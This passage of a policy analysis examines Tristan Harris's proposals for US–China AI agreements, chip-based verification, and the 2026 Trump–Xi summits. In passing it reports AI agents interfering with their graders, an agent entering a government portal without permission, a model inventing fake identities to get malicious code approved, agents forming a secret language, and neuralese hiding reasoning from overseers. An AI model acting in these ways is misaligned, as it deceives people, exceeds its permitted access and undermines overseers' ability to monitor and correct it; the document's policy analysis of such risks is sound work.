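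His April interviews added several more examples, most of which he misremembered:

| Example | Harris's version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Indus Waters Treaty | India and Pakistan signed it during a shooting war, and it lasted over 60 years | They signed it in peacetime in 1960. It survived later wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 |
| Smallpox | The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on vaccines | They did, but the Soviet Union also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon |
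| Arms control | The first US–Soviet talks followed the 1983 film *The Day After* | Talks on limiting strategic weapons began in 1969 |
| Bretton Woods | A month-long conference after the war to stabilise a world with nuclear weapons | A three-week conference on currencies and reconstruction in 1944, a year before the first nuclear test |
| Obama–Xi deal on hacking | A huge theft of US personnel records came the day after the deal, in about 2014 | They made the deal in September 2015, three months after the theft became public. It covered only commercial spying |

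The hacking deal, which Harris mentions as a reason for distrust, went better than he thinks. Security firms saw Chinese commercial hacking fall for a time, although American officials later accused China of resuming it. Smallpox is the more worrying case, because the Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

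### What he would have the two countries agree

Harris's proposals are short, and he usually lists them near the end of an interview. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, he endorsed emergency phones and promises by each country not to pursue certain kinds of AI development (red lines).

The idea of emergency phones comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Harris wants a "red line phone" for AI, so that the American and Chinese leaders both hear about cases like the Alibaba model that began mining cryptocurrency. Such a line would be most useful if runaway AI agents in one country attacked computers in the other, because the victim might assume the attack was deliberate. It would be cheap to set up, but it would work only if both sides answered. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart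 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Harris's broadest red line is a promise not to build superintelligence that people cannot control. But any developer can say its own system is controllable, and nobody has a reliable way to test that before the system exists. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* answers objections like this by arguing that countries with clear, shared goals can work out exact rules once they negotiate. That is a good reason to start talks, though the one-sentence Lima statement took nearly a year.

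Harris is more specific about recursive self-improvement. He told Sam Harris that the law should forbid the "closed-loop" kind, in which someone presses a button and the AI runs all the experiments and rewrites itself repeatedly, and that people who do it should go to jail. Limiting the ban to closed loops is useful because AI already does much of the work of building AI. Harris told Williamson that it was writing 90% of Anthropic's code (The Singju Post). Banning all such use would outlaw normal practice at the leading companies. A closed-loop ban would apply only once people were no longer involved, so a company could technically comply by employing someone to approve whatever the AI suggests.

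He also mentioned a ban on "neuralese", in which a model would pass long strings of numbers, instead of words, from one step of its reasoning to the next. Today's reasoning models write out their working in words before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception or bad intentions. Neuralese might let a model reason more efficiently, but people could not read it. A ban would be the easiest red line to define, because it concerns how engineers build a model and does not require anyone to predict what the model will do. It would not make models safe, since written reasoning can leave out what really led to an answer.

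Tristan Harris does not include autonomous weapons on his list. He told Sam Harris that he would prefer a world without them, but that countries are too far down that path and need "maximum deterrence". So his proposals would leave the military competition largely as it is.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thought a binding treaty against dangerous superintelligence "quite unrealistic, at least in the short term". He said Trump or Xi might want one, but each country's security officials see the other country as a rival. Harris added that these officials would see any promise from the other side as a trick to slow them down while it kept working in secret.

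Sheehan proposed "safety in parallel" instead. Each country would regulate AI because it found the risks unacceptable at home, regardless of what the other did. When one found a better way to control models, it would publish the method or explain it to the other, much as happened with the locks on nuclear weapons. If both eventually had very capable AI and some experience of regulating it, their rules might be similar enough to turn into a treaty.

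This plan requires almost no trust and could start at once. It should work for dangers that a government would want to deal with even without a rival, such as chatbots that help people make bioweapons. It would do much less to slow the race, since in the payoff example each country still does better by racing as long as it expects the other to race. Better methods of control might even encourage both to go faster.

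Scientists in the two countries have gone further than their governments. In July 2025, a group that included the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These are track two talks, whose participants cannot bind their governments. Their statement called on governments to require developers to show that advanced systems are safe before deploying them, set red lines that outsiders can verify, and invest in AI that is safe by design. Xu, who attended as an observer, told Harris that the participants always agreed on basic matters such as loss of control.

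She also explained why this has changed so little. When biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set rules for genetic engineering, university laboratories were doing most of the work. Companies now build the most capable AI, and they have to consider profits and competitors. Some have since shifted slightly. In June 2026 Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at IFP, told Harris that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown. He named no Chinese company, and supporting the option does not commit the three companies to using it.

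### Could each side catch the other cheating?

Williamson asked Harris how anyone would know if a country signed a moratorium but carried on in secret. Harris replied that people had to invent ways to check nuclear agreements too. He discussed the question more fully in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, the podcast on which Fist was speaking. The other guest was Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security.

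Their nuclear examples are better than most of his own. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors X-rayed rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. The X-rays showed a missile's diameter, which was enough to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones, without revealing the rest of the design. (The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty.) Egan added that doubts about whether underground tests could be distinguished from earthquakes had once delayed a test ban, and that monitoring stations later detected all six North Korean tests.

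For AI, Fist and Egan would check the chips, because anyone can copy software but the most capable models need large numbers of chips. Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90%. Many chips already have a secure area that can produce a signed digital fingerprint of the program it ran, so an operator can prove a claim about its work without revealing the details. Patterns in a chip's activity and power use can also help show whether a data centre is training a model or running an existing one.

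A trusted computer can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner.

Human inspectors would carry out the remaining checks. Fist put the world's stock at about 20 million AI chips and estimated that 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90% confidence that they were all where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. Assuming for simplicity that each inspection checks one chip, 10,000 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip if about 4,600 were missing. A cheat could therefore probably not remove enough chips for a large data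 centre without being noticed.

That calculation covers only the chips a country declares. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA missed the programme because it inspected only declared sites. The agency got stronger powers afterwards. Egan said that many untracked AI chips probably already exist, and China makes more of its own each year. China also has reason to distrust American tracking technology. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20 chip.

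The red line on recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to check. Activity patterns can help distinguish training a model from running one, but AI agents doing research are mostly existing models being run, which looks much like ordinary use. Inspectors could stop a big training run more easily than they could find out what thousands of agents were working on.

Time is also short. Egan thought it would take well over a year to make the equipment resistant to tampering by a government. Fist said that a new chip design takes about a year to reach production and at least another year to make up most of the world's computing power. He also said that many people at the leading companies expected recursive self-improvement within 18 months, and that fewer than 50 people were working on the engineering. He suggested starting with existing chips, cameras and inspections, and having OpenAI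 and Anthropic try out the methods on each other. A trial between two American companies is a sensible place to begin, because a failure there would do less harm than one between two governments that relied on the system for their security.

### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who has chaired a risk group at the international body against money laundering, treats distrust as permanent in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), published in September. Wagman proposes that the two countries deal only with catastrophes that neither wants and leave aside surveillance, censorship and military AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs that oblige both to slow or pause particular kinds of work before a dangerous capability arrives, but would not negotiate a permanent speed limit.

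Wagman's possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. She would also count development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing, which would cover neuralese. Governments could use these signs to decide when to act before a red line is crossed, whereas Harris's red lines leave them to argue about whether someone has crossed one.

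Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that keeping the deal makes sense. The payoff example suggests that this standard is within reach, because even with no risk of disaster, a country gains nothing by cheating if it expects its rival to catch it more than half the time and race in response. This assumes that the rival finds out early enough to catch up, which recursive self-improvement might not allow.

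A harder problem for her plan is that some of the warning signs have already appeared. She cites the OpenAI agents that tried to interfere with the system grading them, and Amodei had just reported that AI was speeding up AI research. If Washington and Beijing adopted her signs as they stand, they might have to begin with a slowdown. They could avoid one by setting the thresholds higher, but they would then need to agree on how much more warning they could safely ignore.

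## The Trump–Xi talks of September and November 2026 and Harris's response

Several of the warning signs on Wagman's list were already in the news when Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes two cases besides the OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. News broke in August that an Anthropic model had invented fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

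People who kept their jobs were also worried. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Neither government was receptive at first. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. A slowdown cannot improve both countries' positions relative to each other, so at least one side was wrong. Harris had predicted this kind of suspicion in December 2025, when he said security officials would see any promise from the other side as a trick. On 15 September, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree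 to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts did not expect the two leaders to agree on a slowdown.

### Harris before the summit

On 9 September, Harris took his argument to *TMZ Live*, the show of a celebrity news site. TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026), which mostly paraphrases him, reports that he urged people to press lawmakers to slow down advanced AI. He described about 1,200 AI agents that had organised themselves, created a secret language and set up their own message board. He also repeated his call for the United States and China to stop treating AI as an arms race.

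The host, Harvey Levin, asked whether AI could get into America's nuclear systems. Harris said this was a real concern and cited war games in which AI models repeatedly chose to launch nuclear weapons. But such war games test what a model does once it has authority over the weapons, the situation Biden and Xi promised in Lima to avoid, and not whether it could break in. The agents that hacked other systems that summer are better evidence for his concern, although nuclear command networks are presumably much harder to reach than a government web portal.

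He was more hopeful on 15 September. According to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), he said that new tests had frightened the heads of the AI companies and their scientists. He said pressure from the public and Congress could bring together powerful men who hate losing to each other. He thought the United States and China could come together as well, but said the effort had to include more countries, which could force the two to act.

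### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Trump had already agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold talks on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes further exchanges during trade consultations just before the summit. The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The agreement to hold talks therefore predated September's public alarm, though the alarm may have made an incident channel seem more urgent.

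The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

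China's State Council published almost the same sentences a day later, but with "AI" wherever the American version had "SI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also used "AI" throughout, even though the White House had announced that both leaders would adopt the new term. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The dialogue's name is therefore not evidence that the two governments have begun negotiating over superintelligence in Harris's sense.

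The leaders described the technology differently. Xi said at the summit that the two countries could and should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development. Xi's statement sounds like something Harris might have written, but it committed China to nothing specific. It was also easier for Xi to say than it would have been for Trump, because a country that is behind loses less from caution and may gain if the country ahead slows down. Xi proposed that the two countries work together to guard against "misuse or malicious use", which covers people misusing AI that obeys them but leaves out AI that does not obey, the danger that concerns Harris most.

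Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A treaty between two countries need not involve a global body, so his statement does not strictly rule out what Harris wants, but it does suggest that he would resist giving international inspectors much authority.

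### What analysts made of it

Before the talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important start. The announced channel may fall short of that, since neither government mentioned joint monitoring. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. This is useful evidence for Harris because it suggests that Beijing sees poorly controlled American AI as a danger to China as well as a sign that China is behind.

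CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the summit's working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult. The summit's outcome supports her point, since the governments chose measures that put neither at a disadvantage in the race.

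Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was still unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

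If Bessent described it accurately, the agreement is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he gave a wider and a narrower version in the same interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target would break the wider rule but might be allowed under the narrower one if a person had ordered the operation.

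"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

It is unclear whether China has confirmed the agreement. The AsiaOne report relies on Bessent alone, but both governments published the Washington results in nearly identical words. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

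It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Bessent had announced the launch of a new dialogue on AI. That may have been the promised exchange, or only the opening of the forum for it. The Korea Times had taken the November date to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

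The competition continued in the meantime. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington now lets Nvidia sell them, because China was building its own. The low orders are further evidence that Beijing puts self-reliance ahead of speed, and stronger evidence than China's refusal of the much weaker H20. But Bessent had a reason to make the sales sound harmless, because his administration had approved them.

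### The results beside Harris's proposals

Two weeks after the Washington summit, Harris was still describing an "arms race" on Democracy Now!, where he made his remark about "all of us losing". He also appeared on an episode of the Big Technology Podcast released on 25 November. No published comment by him on the results of either summit has been found, so one can only compare those results with what he had asked for beforehand.

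| What Harris wanted | What came out of Washington and Shenzhen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency phone for AI | A channel for AI incidents, with no public definition of an incident | Met in part |
| An end to treating AI as a race to win | A regular dialogue, alongside tighter chip restrictions | Met in small part |
| A promise not to build uncontrollable superintelligence | General words from Xi about human control | Not met |
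| A ban on closed-loop recursive self-improvement | Nothing reported | Not met |
| A ban on neuralese | Nothing reported | Not met |
| Verification | Nothing reported | Not met |

The incident channel is the closest match, but it may not cover the information Harris most wants the leaders to share. The United States proposed alerts for threats to national security, and the Alibaba model that began mining cryptocurrency might not have qualified, since it did little harm outside the company. It was still a warning about how such models behave, and such warnings are most useful before anyone is hurt. A channel between two countries would also have done little to help Australia when an American AI agent got into its portal.

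Even so, the channel could help Harris's argument more than its modest terms suggest, because regular reports from the other side could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. In the payoff example, a deal holds only if both countries think the risk is high enough, and a government that hears only about its own companies' accidents will probably underestimate it. But each government has reasons to withhold reports, since an incident can embarrass a leading company and an account of how an agent escaped may reveal the agent's capabilities.

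The governments may have gone further on military AI than Harris asked, since he had left autonomous weapons off his list as more or less a lost cause. If Trump and Xi did agree to keep people involved in major military decisions, he was too pessimistic about the area where he expected least. It is also an easier promise than any of his red lines, because commanders generally want to decide for themselves when to start a war, while many AI companies want recursive self-improvement.

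Two months was too short a time to expect all of this, but the slow pace is a problem for Harris because he thinks time is short. If the 18-month forecast that Fist passed on in June 2026 is right, recursive self-improvement will arrive by the end of 2027. The two governments would then have about a year to agree on a red line that neither has yet publicly proposed to the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will take up some of their time.

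### Britain and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Britain tried the kind of pressure Harris had described. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

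Disclosure and independent checks are among the things missing from what Trump and Xi agreed, so the compact could fill gaps. But the G20 is a difficult place for Britain to pursue it, because the G20 works by consensus and Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

Britain also has little leverage over other countries. The Netherlands and Taiwan are better placed to copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines and the chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese. But withholding machines or chips from the United States would be a serious risk for either country, especially Taiwan, which depends on American support against China.
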